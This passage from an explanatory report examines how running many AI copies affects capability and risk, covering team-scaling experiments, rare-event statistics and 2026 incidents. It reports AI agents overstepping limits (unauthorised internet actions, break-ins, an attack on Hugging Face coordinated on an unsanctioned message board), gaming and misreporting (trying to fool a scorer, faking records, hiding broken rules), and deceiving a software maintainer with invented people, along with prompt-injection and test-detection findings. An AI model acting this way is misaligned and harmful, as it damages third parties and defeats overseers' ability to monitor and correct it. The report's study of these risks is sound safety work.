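1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*)

This is the formula for effective copies written another way, with the sequential share in place of *ρ*. So the middle column below gives both the speed-up when 10% of a job must happen in sequence and the number of effective copies when *ρ* is 0.1.

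| Copies | Chance of at least one success, at 1% each | Speed-up if 10% of the job is sequential | Speed-up if 50% is sequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 5.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 100 | 63% | 9.2 times | 2.0 times |
| 500 | 99% | 9.8 times | 2.0 times |
| 1 million | practically 100% | 10 times | 2 times |

Amdahl's law assumes a job of fixed size. The computer scientist John Gustafson pointed out in 1988 that people who get more processors usually take on bigger jobs, and the sequential part often doesn't grow with the job. A single break-in is mostly sequential, because a copy has to see what is on one machine before it can plan how to reach the next, so extra copies would hardly speed it up. Searching ten thousand organisations for a way in is almost entirely parallel, and extra copies could widen that search almost without limit.

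*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) compared the performance of teams of GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash agents with the predictions of Amdahl's law. The agents had preassigned parts of tasks such as writing a mathematics library, and the researchers varied how much of the work depended on earlier steps. As the law predicts, extra agents generally helped more when 90% of the work was parallel than when 50% or 20% was, though the size of the gain depended on the model.

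Amdahl's law is also optimistic because it leaves out the overhead of coordination. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) measured that overhead by comparing lone agents with four kinds of team: agents that never communicated, agents under a coordinator, agents that debated as equals, and a mix of the last two. The study used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, for 260 combinations in all, and gave the teams and the lone agents the same total budget.

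- On financial analysis, all the teams did better, and those with a coordinator did best, with a success score 80.8% above that of lone agents. One agent could read company filings while another read the news and a third looked at operations.
- On planning tasks in the video game Minecraft, all the teams did worse, by 39% to 70%. A lone agent could make a wall by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting it. A team would assign one agent to look up the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see.
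- On fixing software bugs, teams did 2% to 15% worse. On tasks in a computer terminal, the results ranged from 2% better to 19% worse.

On average, teams did 0.3% worse than lone agents. Teams tended to do worse when a lone agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time, and this finding held up best under stricter statistical checks. Coordination also took up a larger share of the work as teams grew. Reasoning steps rose roughly as the 1.7th power of team size, so doubling a team more than tripled them. Kim and colleagues concluded that, with a fixed budget, each agent can do too little reasoning once a team has more than three or four agents.

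This is good evidence that splitting a fixed budget among more agents rarely helps much. It is weaker evidence against the first premise, because a developer that starts more copies usually gives them more computing power too. The largest teams also had only nine agents, and the models were from 2025.

Other experiments let the total budget grow. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) tested teams of one, three, five and seven agents on research tasks. Larger teams usually did better, but with one model a team of three beat a team of five. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), agents building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent in teams of about eight. Larger teams used more per agent because coordination added more tokens than dividing the work saved.

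*Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) looked at which parts of a job extra agents speed up. The agents had to rebuild 200 programs, from small utilities to the video tool FFmpeg, using only a working copy of each program and its documentation. A lead agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6, could hand parts of the job to worker agents. Teams wrote better programs than a lone agent, but cost three to seven times as much and usually took longer.

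Most of the gain came from planning. When workers only explored how the original program behaved, and the lead wrote and checked the code itself, the team did as well as one that used workers throughout, at half the cost. Adding explorers kept helping in teams of up to 17 agents, but adding agents to write code stopped helping beyond four, because they split the program into more files that the lead then had to fit together. Many attacks also begin with exploring an unfamiliar program for weaknesses, so extra copies might help with that part of a break-in. On a different set of tasks, where the layout of the program was given in advance, extra agents helped most with writing the code.

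### Passing on what one copy finds

Lone agents waste effort because each has to discover everything for itself. Wang and colleagues also put their agents into teams of ten that shared a forum, with no manager or assigned roles. They then compared 100 agents working alone, ten separate teams of ten, and, on four of the tasks, a single team of 100. They scored each setup by its best result.

The ten teams beat the 100 lone agents on 10 of the 12 tasks and scored 27% higher on average across all 12. The gain was largest on tasks where lone agents rarely made progress. On the mathematical proof, the best lone agent scored 19 out of 100 and the best team about 55. On the browser exploit, the best team scored about 17% higher than the best lone agent. Wang and colleagues warn that safety tests of single agents may therefore understate what teams can do.

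The agents mostly shared short reports of what they had tried and how it scored. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a teammate's new best solution within ten minutes. This spreads good ideas quickly, but it also pulls everyone towards the same idea. On all four tasks, the single team of 100 did worse than the ten teams, by 8% to 30%, and also worse than a team of 64. On two of the tasks, it did worse than the best of 100 agents who never communicated.

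The comparison isn't entirely fair to the large teams. Wang and colleagues ran only one to five teams of each size above ten, and in the largest teams the forum showed agents only the newest and unread posts. A better forum might have raised the best team size. Still, the result matches the other experiments, in which sharing helped small groups a lot and then the copies started to think alike.

Large groups can also develop preferences that a single copy doesn't have. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, simulated copies that met in random pairs, each choosing one of two words and scoring points if they matched. They measured how likely four models were to choose each word after any recent history of play, then used those probabilities to simulate groups of up to around 10,000. Small groups settled on one word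 or the other partly by luck, but above a certain size, every group that reached agreement settled on the same word. The threshold was two copies for one model and word pair and about 10,000 for another. For one word pair, a single copy of Llama 3.1 preferred one word, while groups of six or more tended to settle on the other.

These preferences between words don't measure skill, but they do show that a test of one copy, or of 50, can miss how 10,000 will behave. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) tested groups of 20 to 500 agents and found that the majority's influence stayed about the same or grew slightly as groups got larger. The paper predicts that large groups will be at least as prone as groups of 50 to settling on a bad position together.

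In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, agents cooperated without anyone at OpenAI having set them up to do so.

### What extra agents bought OpenAI's researchers

Experiments use tasks that researchers have chosen, but OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes what happened when the company gave its own research staff agents to use as they liked. Until June 2026, the agents ran for fewer hours in total than the researchers worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing power a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000.

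OpenAI doesn't claim that its research output quadrupled, as it would have if an hour of an agent's time were worth an hour of a researcher's. It reports that researchers wrote code faster and ran more experiments than at any time since it began counting in January 2025, but its computing power had also grown. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and only a tiny share of the agents' output was high-level planning. One visible effect is that fewer people came to the office hours where teams helped colleagues fix their experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

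OpenAI expects the overall pace of research to grow more slowly than these counts, because the work agents can't do becomes the bottleneck. Anthropic reports a similar gap between how productive its researchers feel and how fast its models improve. Both companies are describing their own work, and their figures measure activity better than results. The figures suggest that extra copies do a lot of real work inside AI companies, but much less than their number would imply.

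### Number and skill are not fully separate

One reason to treat the number of running copies as its own dimension is that a developer can change it without changing the model's weights. However, the effect of adding copies depends so heavily on the model's skill that separating the two may mislead.

In a 2023 post, Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, proposed measuring artificial general intelligence (AGI) against people who have limited time. A *t-AGI* beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t*. Ngo extended this to groups, defining a *(t,n)-AGI* as a system that beats *n* experts working together for time *t*. A system that outperforms all of humanity working together for a year would be a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI.

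The *n* in this definition counts people, and Ngo set aside how many copies of the AI system run, or for how long. He expected the main difficulty to be whether a system could do a task at all, and thought that once it could, it would almost always need only a negligible share of the world's computing power. On that view, the number of copies hardly matters. But his two quantities help describe what many copies are good at. A million copies that can each do an hour of good work might match a crowd of experts who have an hour each, yet do worse than one expert who has a month, if the month's work can't be broken into hours.

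Running more copies and giving each copy more time to think also use the same chips, so a developer can trade one for the other. On a machine-learning task, Wang and colleagues found that adding a second agent helped more than giving one agent more time. Letting one agent work for 12 hours instead of 6 raised its average score only from 52.0 to 52.7. Giving the extra 6 hours to a second agent instead, and letting the two share notes, raised the score by 5.4 points. This result comes from one task and one model.

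More copies can sometimes make up for a weaker model. For the price of five agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, Wang and colleagues could run several teams of their small model, and the teams did better on four of eight tasks. Extra teams kept finding better answers because the small model's scores varied much more than the strong model's, which were consistently high and improved little with more runs.

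Cooperation is a skill, however, and some models are bad at it. When Samway and colleagues let the lead agent keep working while its workers were busy, it often acted on partial results or finished the task before the workers were done. Clearer instructions mostly fixed this. Wang and colleagues found that when one agent managed nine others, the team did worse than agents that never communicated, because the workers waited for the manager. A developer could therefore get more from the same number of copies of an unchanged model by writing better instructions or building a better forum. A future model that coordinates better would get more from every extra copy.

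### Kasparov against the World

In 1999, the world chess champion Garry Kasparov played a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries. The World Team had a day to vote on each move. Four strong young players recommended moves, and the team discussed ideas on a public message board. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months.

The game against Kasparov is a hard case for anyone who thinks that enough people, or copies, can outdo one much more skilled opponent. But the format suited the team badly. It had one board and could make only one move at a time, so it couldn't try 50,000 moves and keep the best. Nobody could be certain a move was good before playing it, and each move depended on the last. Beginners' votes counted as much as experts' votes, and Kasparov could read the team's public discussions.

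Even so, the team did far better than almost any of its members could have done alone. Most would have lost to Kasparov much sooner, and he said afterwards that he had never put so much effort into a game. By splitting the analysis and letting a few strong players organise it, 50,000 mostly ordinary players gave the champion real trouble, though they didn't reach his level.

Containing many copies differs from this game because the copies don't have to share a board. If 50,000 people had each played Kasparov separately on the same day, he would not have had time to make all his moves. Most guards defend many systems at once, and an attacker may only need to get into one. But the copies are in something like the World Team's position when a task has to go well at every step, such as keeping a stolen copy of the weights running for months without anyone noticing.

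### Whether a million copies make one capable whole

*We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, a post by devrandom, argues that one human-level AI would pose minimal risk, but a million copies could act together as a collective superintelligence. A *compute overhang* exists when, by the time people develop the software for powerful AI, there is already enough hardware to run many copies of it. The post estimates the number of copies from Llama 3, which Meta trained on about 24,000 H100 chips. Each chip can produce about 2,000 tokens a second with the finished model, so at 40 tokens a second per copy, the same chips could run about 1.2 million copies. devrandom assumes that the same ratio of copies to training chips will hold for the first human-level AI.

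His main reason is that the copies would be identical. Each could understand text that another wrote, and anything one of them learned by further training could go to all the others at once, while people have to teach each other slowly. Some commenters replied that identical copies might be worse. Cole Wyeth said that groups of people probably gain a lot from their differences, and another commenter said that a million identical twins would share the same blind spots. A third said that 8 billion human minds already exist, so an extra million or so would need some special advantage to matter.

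One commenter in the discussion asked whether intelligence "stacks", so that 100,000 copies of GPT-4 working together could be as smart as a much later model. Based on the evidence so far, he thought they could not. He expected copies to stack roughly as people do in organisations, which get much more work done than one person without being much smarter.

The 2026 experiments had more mixed results. Teams of copies of a small model solved problems that hardly any copies working alone could make progress on, and sometimes did better than a much stronger model at the same price. But the gains stopped at fairly small team sizes, and one team of 100 did worse than ten teams of ten. No experiment has put anything like a million copies on one problem, so nobody knows whether better organisation would raise the limit by a factor of two or a thousand.

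The participants also argued about whether copies could share what they learn by changing their weights. One commenter objected that models trained further on different tasks cannot simply be merged, because training a model on one task tends to make it worse at others. Another replied that companies already train single models on thousands of chips by combining many small updates. He imagined a million working copies sending anything new or difficult to a central group of chips, which would keep training the model and send out the updated weights.

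That might work very well, but it would change the model. Its skill per copy would rise as it learned, so the argument would no longer be about number alone. Copies of an unchanged model have to share through messages, files and other traces, which guards can read or block if they know where to look. The copies may also need fewer messages than people would. On their multiple-choice questions, Bertalanič and Fortuna measured a *ρ* of about 0.97 before the copies had communicated. Such uniformity makes repeated tries nearly useless, but it could help copies act together, since each could often predict what the others would do.

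## How rare misbehaviour becomes likely over many runs

Running more copies of a model can get more work done, but it also makes it more likely that at least one copy will try something harmful, even if the copies don't cooperate. A developer whose model almost never misbehaves can still see misbehaviour every day if it runs the model often enough.

Call one copy working on one task from start to finish a *run*. If a developer starts *N* runs a day and each has a probability *q* of going wrong in a particular way, then

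expected events per day = *N* × *q*

Suppose *q* is one in a million and the developer starts 10 million runs a day, which 100,000 copies could manage if each finished a run about every 14 minutes. The expected number of events is then ten a day. If the runs are independent, the chance of a day with no events is about 1 in 22,000.

Each such event is an attempt, which may fail. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds, ten attempts a day lead to one success every ten days on average. Better models would raise the share that succeed, while more runs raise the number of attempts. Investigators have to look into every attempt, whether or not it succeeds. If the rate of attempts per run, *q*, is one in a million, investigators who can handle 20 cases a day can keep up with 20 million runs a day. If it is one in 10,000, they can keep up with only 200,000. A developer therefore needs to know *q* fairly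 well to work out how many runs its staff can handle.

### What a clean test can rule out

A developer might run a new model 10,000 times before release and see no misbehaviour. If the true rate of misbehaviour were *q* per run, the chance of this result would be (1 − *q*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. That chance is 5% when *q* is about 3 in 10,000, so the test would probably have exposed any higher rate. In general, the 95% upper bound on the rate after *n* runs without misbehaviour is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the *rule of three*.

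At 10 million runs a day, a rate of 3 in 10,000 means 3,000 events a day. The test can't distinguish that from ten events a day, or zero. To bring the bound down to one in a million, the developer would need 3 million clean runs. To be confident of no more than one event a day on average, it would need 30 million, which is three days of deployment. For behaviour this rare, the deployment is the first test that is large enough. Relying on it may be acceptable if each event is minor and the developer is watching, but not if a single event could be a disaster.

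The rule also assumes that the test runs are a fair sample of real runs. Users bring tasks that no tester thought of, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which share weights but have different safeguards, reports signs inside the model that it sometimes detected a test without mentioning this in its written reasoning.

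### Forecasting from the worst queries

Counting events wastes most of the information in a small test. A query that has never produced a harmful answer may still have a small, measurable probability of producing one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) calls this the query's *elicitation probability* and estimates it by running the query many times or from the probabilities the model assigns to a particular answer.

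They then use the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test to estimate how the highest one will grow as queries are added. If *Q*(*n*) is the level that only one query in *n* reaches, they find that −log *Q*(*n*) shrinks roughly as a power of *n*. Suppose, with invented figures, that the level is one in a million (10⁻⁶) for 100 queries and one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) for 1,000 queries. In base 10, −log *Q*(*n*) has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with every tenfold increase in queries, the level will be about 1 in 460 for 10,000 queries and 1 in 60 for 100,000. The developer would probably have seen no harmful answer in the test, but could forecast that a deployment of 100,000 queries will include one that draws a harmful answer about once in 60 tries.

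Most of the experiments concerned attempts to get instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and checked them against 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast for the most dangerous query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the worst ten, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for theirs. Low forecasts are the dangerous kind because they make a model look safer than it is.

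Another experiment, by Jones and colleagues, is closer to containment. They generated 100,000 different sets of standing instructions that gave a model roles in fields such as sales and medicine, then asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying its weights elsewhere. In tests where no instructions led the model to choose the bad answer, they forecast how often instructions that did would turn up. These forecasts were off by a factor of about 11 on average, compared with more than 10,000 for the simpler method.

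An error of that size still matters to the guards. If the forecast is ten events a day, the true figure could easily be one or a hundred, and a staff that can handle 20 would be overwhelmed by a hundred. The method is also untested at the scale of a real deployment. Jones and colleagues never forecast more than a thousandfold increase, whereas going from a test of 1,000 runs to 10 million a day is a ten-thousandfold increase. Their test queries also came from the same source as the queries they were forecasting, and they acknowledge that real attackers adapt and users find new uses for a model. Answers to multiple-choice questions may be a poor guide to what an agent would do over several hours with a network connection.

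### The UK institute's 122 runs

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AI agents in a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it had set seven models a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks and run it 122 times, and ten of the runs included unauthorised actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI considered this the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

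Incidents occurred in ten of 122 runs, or about 8%, but the rate varied widely between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten, out of 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for one, out of 35. The other five models had no incidents in a combined 44 runs. By the rule of three, 44 runs without an incident are compatible with a rate of up to about 7%, so they don't show that those models are safe.

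At 8%, 10 million runs a day would produce over 800,000 incidents, but there are good reasons not to apply this rate to normal use. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access, switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, and did not tell the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also implied that the challenge had no solution within the permitted scope. Similar pressure contributed to the attack by OpenAI's agents that month. People asking a chatbot for a recipe create none of these conditions, and AISI found no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing.

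The faulty prompts don't fully explain this behaviour, however, because some agents acted this way even when they had the instructions they needed. The result is most useful as a warning to organisations that give agents hard tasks, open internet access and few safeguards, as AI companies do in research. Such an organisation should expect incidents if it runs thousands of these tasks.

The timing also matters for the guards' capacity, because AISI took far longer to notice the behaviour than to stop it, even with only 122 runs. The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring picked up traffic through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff then ended every run within an hour.

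### Rates from larger samples

After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. In six of them, about 1 in 23,500, the model broke into real systems belonging to three organisations in total. These runs lacked the usual safeguards. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a setup error left the connection open, and they mostly treated the real systems as part of the exercise.

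Anthropic has also published rates from monitoring the use of its models inside the company. It found that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety filters or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored *completions* (single responses by the model). It reported that Claude Opus 5 tried to get around filters, network restrictions and similar controls in fewer than 0.01% of completions too, and described this rate as comparable to that of Mythos 5. *Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that early versions of that model broke rules and then tried to hide it in fewer than 0.001% of interactions.

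| Source | What it counted | Rate | Events in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Test runs with unauthorised actions on the live internet | 1 in 12 | about 820,000 |
| Anthropic, review of tests | Test runs that broke into real systems | 1 in 23,500 | about 430 |
| Anthropic, internal monitoring | Completions in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safeguards | under 1 in 10,000 | under 1,000 |
| *Section 4a* | Interactions in which early versions of Mythos Preview broke rules and hid it | under 1 in 100,000 | under 100 |

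The rows measure different things, so they can't be ranked. A rate per completion can look much smaller than a rate per run. If an agent needs 100 completions for a task and the events are spread evenly, a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 completions allows almost 1 task in 100 to include an event. If each of the roughly one billion agent decisions that Anthropic analysed in August 2026 were one completion, the same ceiling would allow about 100,000 events that month, or more than 3,000 a day. The true number could be far lower, since Anthropic gives only a ceiling.

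Most of these events were probably minor. Anthropic says the model was trying to finish the user's task in each case, and that the monitoring found no overtly malicious actions or long-running deception. But monitoring can only count the misbehaviour it detects. The earliest of the six break-ins happened in April, and Anthropic didn't find them until it searched in late July. The two affected organisations it had managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

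### Runs that fail together

The formula for expected events holds whether or not runs are independent. Independence affects how the events are spread over time, which can matter more to the guards than the average does. If events are independent and average ten a day, guards who can handle 20 cases a day would be overloaded on about one day in 630 and would soon catch up. If instead no copy misbehaves on 999 days out of 1,000, and a faulty update makes 10,000 copies misbehave on the remaining day, the average is still ten a day. But the guards would have nothing to do for almost three years and then 500 days' work at once.

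Because copies share their weights, a trigger that works on one will often work on the others. Anthropic's tests of *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that an agent reads, show how strong this effect can be. In one test, Fable 5.1 agents using a web browser faced each of 110 scenarios ten times. Without extra safeguards, 29 of the 1,100 attacks succeeded. These successes fell in only 10 scenarios, compared with the roughly 26 expected if every attack had had the same independent chance of success.

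Clustering also makes a clean test weaker evidence. Bertalanič and Fortuna's formula for effective copies applies to test runs too. If the correlation *ρ* between runs is only 0.01, 10,000 runs give about as much information as 99 independent ones, and the upper bound on the misbehaviour rate after a clean test rises from 3 in 10,000 to roughly 3 in 100. Testers can learn more by varying the tasks and conditions than by repeating the same ones.

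The July incidents were heavily clustered. AISI traced most of its 19 actions to a single agent's sustained effort. That agent also left accounts and materials on GitHub, a code-sharing site, with an offer to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used what it had left. One run's misbehaviour therefore made misbehaviour in other runs more likely, even though AISI had set the agents to work separately.

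Four of Anthropic's six break-ins hit the same organisation, because an invented company in the test shared its name with a real website. In all four runs, the model eventually noted in its reasoning that the system was real but carried on. The other two break-ins involved two different models, so shared weights can't have linked all six. The runs shared a faulty test setup, and a developer that gives a million copies the same tools and instructions can spread its own mistake to all of them in the same way.

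Training can also give every copy the same fault. While training Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that some computer-use exercises had accidentally rewarded the model for guessing passwords and other credentials, and that the habit had spread to exercises that didn't reward it.

### One correction for every copy

The same uniformity makes misbehaviour easier to correct. A developer that finds a fault in one copy can add a filter or rewrite the instructions for every copy it runs, without changing the weights. An employer who catches one dishonest clerk learns little about the others and can't quickly change them all. When Anthropic repeated the browser test with its strongest safeguards on, none of the 1,100 attacks succeeded. If a few triggers cause most of the events, removing each one prevents many events.

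Correcting the weights takes longer and produces a different model. Anthropic removed the exercises that rewarded guessing credentials, but only from later training. A new model can have the same fault as the old one. One of Anthropic's testing partners caught Fable 5.1 reading files outside its *sandbox*, the sealed-off environment it was supposed to work in. The partner then found that the previous model, Fable 5, had used the same security hole.

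A filter can introduce a weakness. When Anthropic's filter flags a request as related to cyberattacks, its system passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In a test with an automated attacker trained on the same 40 scenarios, 57% of the attempts to hijack Fable 5.1's coding agent succeeded. All the successes came through the older model, even though Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself. Another safeguard, which checks the text an agent reads for hidden instructions, reduced the success rate to 13%.

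## The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents at once. About 1,200 of them came to use a message board that OpenAI had neither set up nor allowed, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face that lasted several days. This attack is the best-documented case of many copies acting together against their developer's wishes. Most of the agents that misbehaved in AISI's and Anthropic's tests did so without help from other copies.

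Most of what is publicly known comes from two reports released on 26 August 2026. OpenAI wrote one. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices reading records of what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI didn't pay them, but it gave them free use of its models, chose the dates they covered and could remove confidential details.

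### The test the agents were taking

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill with 898 tasks. Each task names a program and a known flaw in it, and the agent must use that flaw to retrieve hidden text called a *flag*. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block such work to measure the most the models could do. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in its own sandbox without internet access. But all the sandboxes got their software from one internal Artifactory service, and agents could see traces that others left there.

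Many of the tasks were probably impossible. Wijk and colleagues report that ExploitGym's creators think 30% to 40% of the programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model. Some agents had budgets that let them work for days, which gave those with impossible tasks plenty of time to look for another way to pass.

### From a note in May to the attack in July

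Agents had begun leaving each other messages two months earlier, during training. On 12 May, an agent that couldn't get a file it needed left a note in Artifactory asking any other agent to upload it. Other agents found notes like this and added their own.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training start to leave each other notes in Artifactory. |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through Artifactory. Around this time, an OpenAI team notices the messages and some of the forbidden internet access. |
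| 26–27 June | Agents taking ExploitGym gain administrator rights over Artifactory. A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff advise that there is no need to stop the test. |
| 4–7 July | Heavy traffic from agents makes Artifactory unavailable. OpenAI finds the break-in, rebuilds the service, which erases the messages, and restarts its tests. |
| 8 July | Agents find a new way to leave messages and set up the main board. |
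| 10 July | An agent finds Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet and posts them on the board. |
| 11 July | Agents extract private data from Hugging Face and, 11 hours later, run their own commands on its servers. Hundreds join in. |
| 12 July | Many agents stop running at the same moment, for reasons the investigators couldn't establish. Others carry on. |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks the remaining agents out. |
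| 16–17 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack. OpenAI contacts it as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI's data. |
| 19–20 July | An alert about activity in OpenAI's own systems leads its staff to evidence that its agents carried out the attack. |

By the end, the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. OpenAI calculates that they went from controlling one program on one server to having administrator access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours.

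OpenAI had known about the messages since May and about unusual activity in ExploitGym since June. It says its incident-response leaders did not grasp the significance of the message board in early July, when they might have kept the tests switched off. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, stresses that OpenAI learned its agents were the attackers only about a week after the attack.

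### How the agents divided the work

An agent started the main board late on 8 July, calling itself PHASEONE10841 after its task. It had concluded that the task was impossible and noticed that other agents were using the same service, so it posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

The next morning another agent joined the board with the same task and a much larger budget, so PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects. The new agent reasoned that it should find ways to delegate instead of doing everything itself. It sent hundreds of assignments to other agents and became the most important coordinator. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point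 received work that traced back to it.

When the attack on Hugging Face began, other agents took over as coordinators and assigned agents to separate "lanes". The original coordinator gave out a few related jobs and seems to have stopped once these turned up nothing useful.

The agents also invented rules for working together. They had words for claiming a job, asking others to hold off and vetoing a plan. Two agents separately thought of personal mailboxes. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically. These rules worked unevenly. One agent that wanted to email a real researcher for access to data asked the board first, received a veto and dropped the idea. Another announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes, and went ahead when none came.

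The agents' messages were often so short that a person would have needed a lot of background to follow them, yet other agents seemed to understand them at once. Wijk and colleagues suggest this may be because the agents ran on the same or similar models and had similar tasks.

### Agents that gave up their own runs

The agents learned some things that no agent could have learned alone. The scoring program ran only after an agent had submitted its answer and stopped. An agent could leave something behind to observe the scoring, but only other agents could see the result, through the board. Several agents tried this, and on 11 July one of them, with technical help from about half a dozen others, managed to send back part of the command that started the scorer.

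Such attempts could ruin the agent's own score, and other experiments could crash its machine. The coordinator therefore appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and urged them to volunteer. One volunteer said it would test a way of resetting its machine, but it never reported back, and within ten minutes other agents were warning everyone not to repeat the test. Another agent had a very large budget left and worried that volunteering would waste its chance. Others told it to go ahead, and it agreed, reasoning that its chances were probably close to zero anyway.

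Many of the agents had less to lose than this suggests, because they had already seen the correct flag for their task in a way they thought would disqualify them. They described themselves as "poisoned", and if they were going to fail anyway, they lost little by giving up the run. But Wijk and colleagues also found that agents freely shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and noticed no agents trying to benefit from the others' work without contributing.

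They conclude that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. This is clearest for the scoring experiments, which needed at least two agents. They acknowledge that nobody knows how hard the other milestones were, and that much of the coordination may have distracted the agents more than it helped. By 13 July the group still had no general way to fool the scorer.

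### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. Submitting these flags would have earned them full marks, because OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had got its flag. But the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that a model would review the record of their work and fail them if they hadn't used the intended flaw. So they spent most of the next few days looking for ways to get past this nonexistent check, such as falsifying their own records.

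Hugging Face hosts test data and records of earlier runs by AI agents, and the agents hoped that some of it would reveal how the scoring worked. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. About 60 mainly wanted to understand the scorer, and about 30 mainly wanted solutions or other agents' records. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions. The two motives overlap, since an old record might contain both solutions and information about the scorer, and the investigators had no time to check the classifications carefully. But wanting to understand the scorer explains the agents' behaviour better, because they already had the flags.

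The agents knew that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. At least one refused to take part. Another reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of all the transcripts found between three and six cases in which an agent considered telling a human about the misbehaviour, and none in which an agent tried to.

Joining the board made a large difference to whether an agent took part in the attack. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, the least that "tens of thousands" can mean, then at most 6% used the board. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part. Estimates of how often a single agent misbehaves would not account for this spread, because an agent's behaviour depended on whether it had met the others.

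### More records than people could read

The three investigators had six days and ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. If the average was only 2 million, the total was 2.6 billion tokens. At the 240,000 tokens a day that Epoch AI uses for human thought, one person would need more than 40 years of working days to read them.

The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that the investigators sometimes didn't catch for a while. One overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One attacking agent had disguised malicious code as a harmless change, and the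 agent that summarised the case didn't make clear that this was deceptive.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two attacking models, and Wijk and colleagues say they can't rule out that it misled them. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that the attacking agents had faked, though all the known fakes were small tests. The numbers of agents and messages are fairly certain, because the investigators could trace most messages to the agents that wrote them. The agents' goals and how well they cooperated are less certain.

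The investigators also needed more records than OpenAI first gave them. The first set of about 285 transcripts covered only about 30% of the activity against Hugging Face, while the final set covered more than 90% of the activity on the board. Investigating this many copies was hard even after the attack, when the agents could no longer interfere, and guards doing the same work during an attack have less time and worse information.

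### Whether ten copies could have done it

Nobody has rerun the test with fewer agents, so the evidence on how much their number mattered is indirect. Even one copy can break into an organisation, as single runs did in Anthropic's tests when the internet connection was already open.

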